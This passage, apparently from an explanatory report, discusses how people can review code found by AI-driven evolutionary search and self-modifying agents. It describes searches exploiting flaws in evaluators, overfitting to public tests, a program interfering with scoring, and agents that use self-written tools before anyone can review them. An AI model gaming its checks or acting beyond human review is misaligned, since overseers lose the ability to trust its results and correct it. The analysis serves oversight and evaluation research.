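Readable code lets people reject a bad change before it does harm, which they can't do by reading a network's weights. Novikov and colleagues give several examples. AlphaEvolve proposed removing some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, and chip designers confirmed that the circuit would still work. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the code that runs language models by 32%, and experts confirmed that the new version was correct for every possible input. Engineers also limited the data-centre formula to ranking machines that another program had already found suitable for a job, so a poor formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it.

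This kind of review can be manageable even when a search is large. The 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected produced 10,672 different programs, about 88 per run, but someone who wanted to use a run's result would have to read only the winning program. People can also make the winner easier to read by having AlphaEvolve use a language model to grade programs for simplicity and include the grade in their scores.

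Self-modifying agents are harder to review, because each agent in the archive may write the code of later ones. Newer systems could leave even less time for review. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of all of an agent's descendants to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. If the agent uses a tool as soon as it has written it, a person can only review the tool afterwards.

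Experience with ordinary AI-written code suggests that the extra work is real. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study of software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Development sped up for a while, but complexity and warnings from automatic code checks rose and stayed higher. Those projects weren't using evolutionary search, which can produce alternatives even faster.

A faster search is also more likely to exploit flaws in the evaluator, because it tries more candidates. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 gets a perfect score because of a flaw in the test. A search has about a 10% chance of finding such a candidate in 1,000 tries, and is almost certain to find one in 100,000. Intelligent mutations should help by reducing the number of candidates a search needs, but a capable model may also find such flaws more often than random mutation would.

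Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. Even a carefully made test can be too narrow. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored competitive-programming solutions on private tests that the searches hadn't used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606 on them.

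The researchers recommend reporting a private score next to every public one. That would expose a program that fits the public tests too closely, but not necessarily one that interferes with the scoring, since the checker in the marker experiment was already private.
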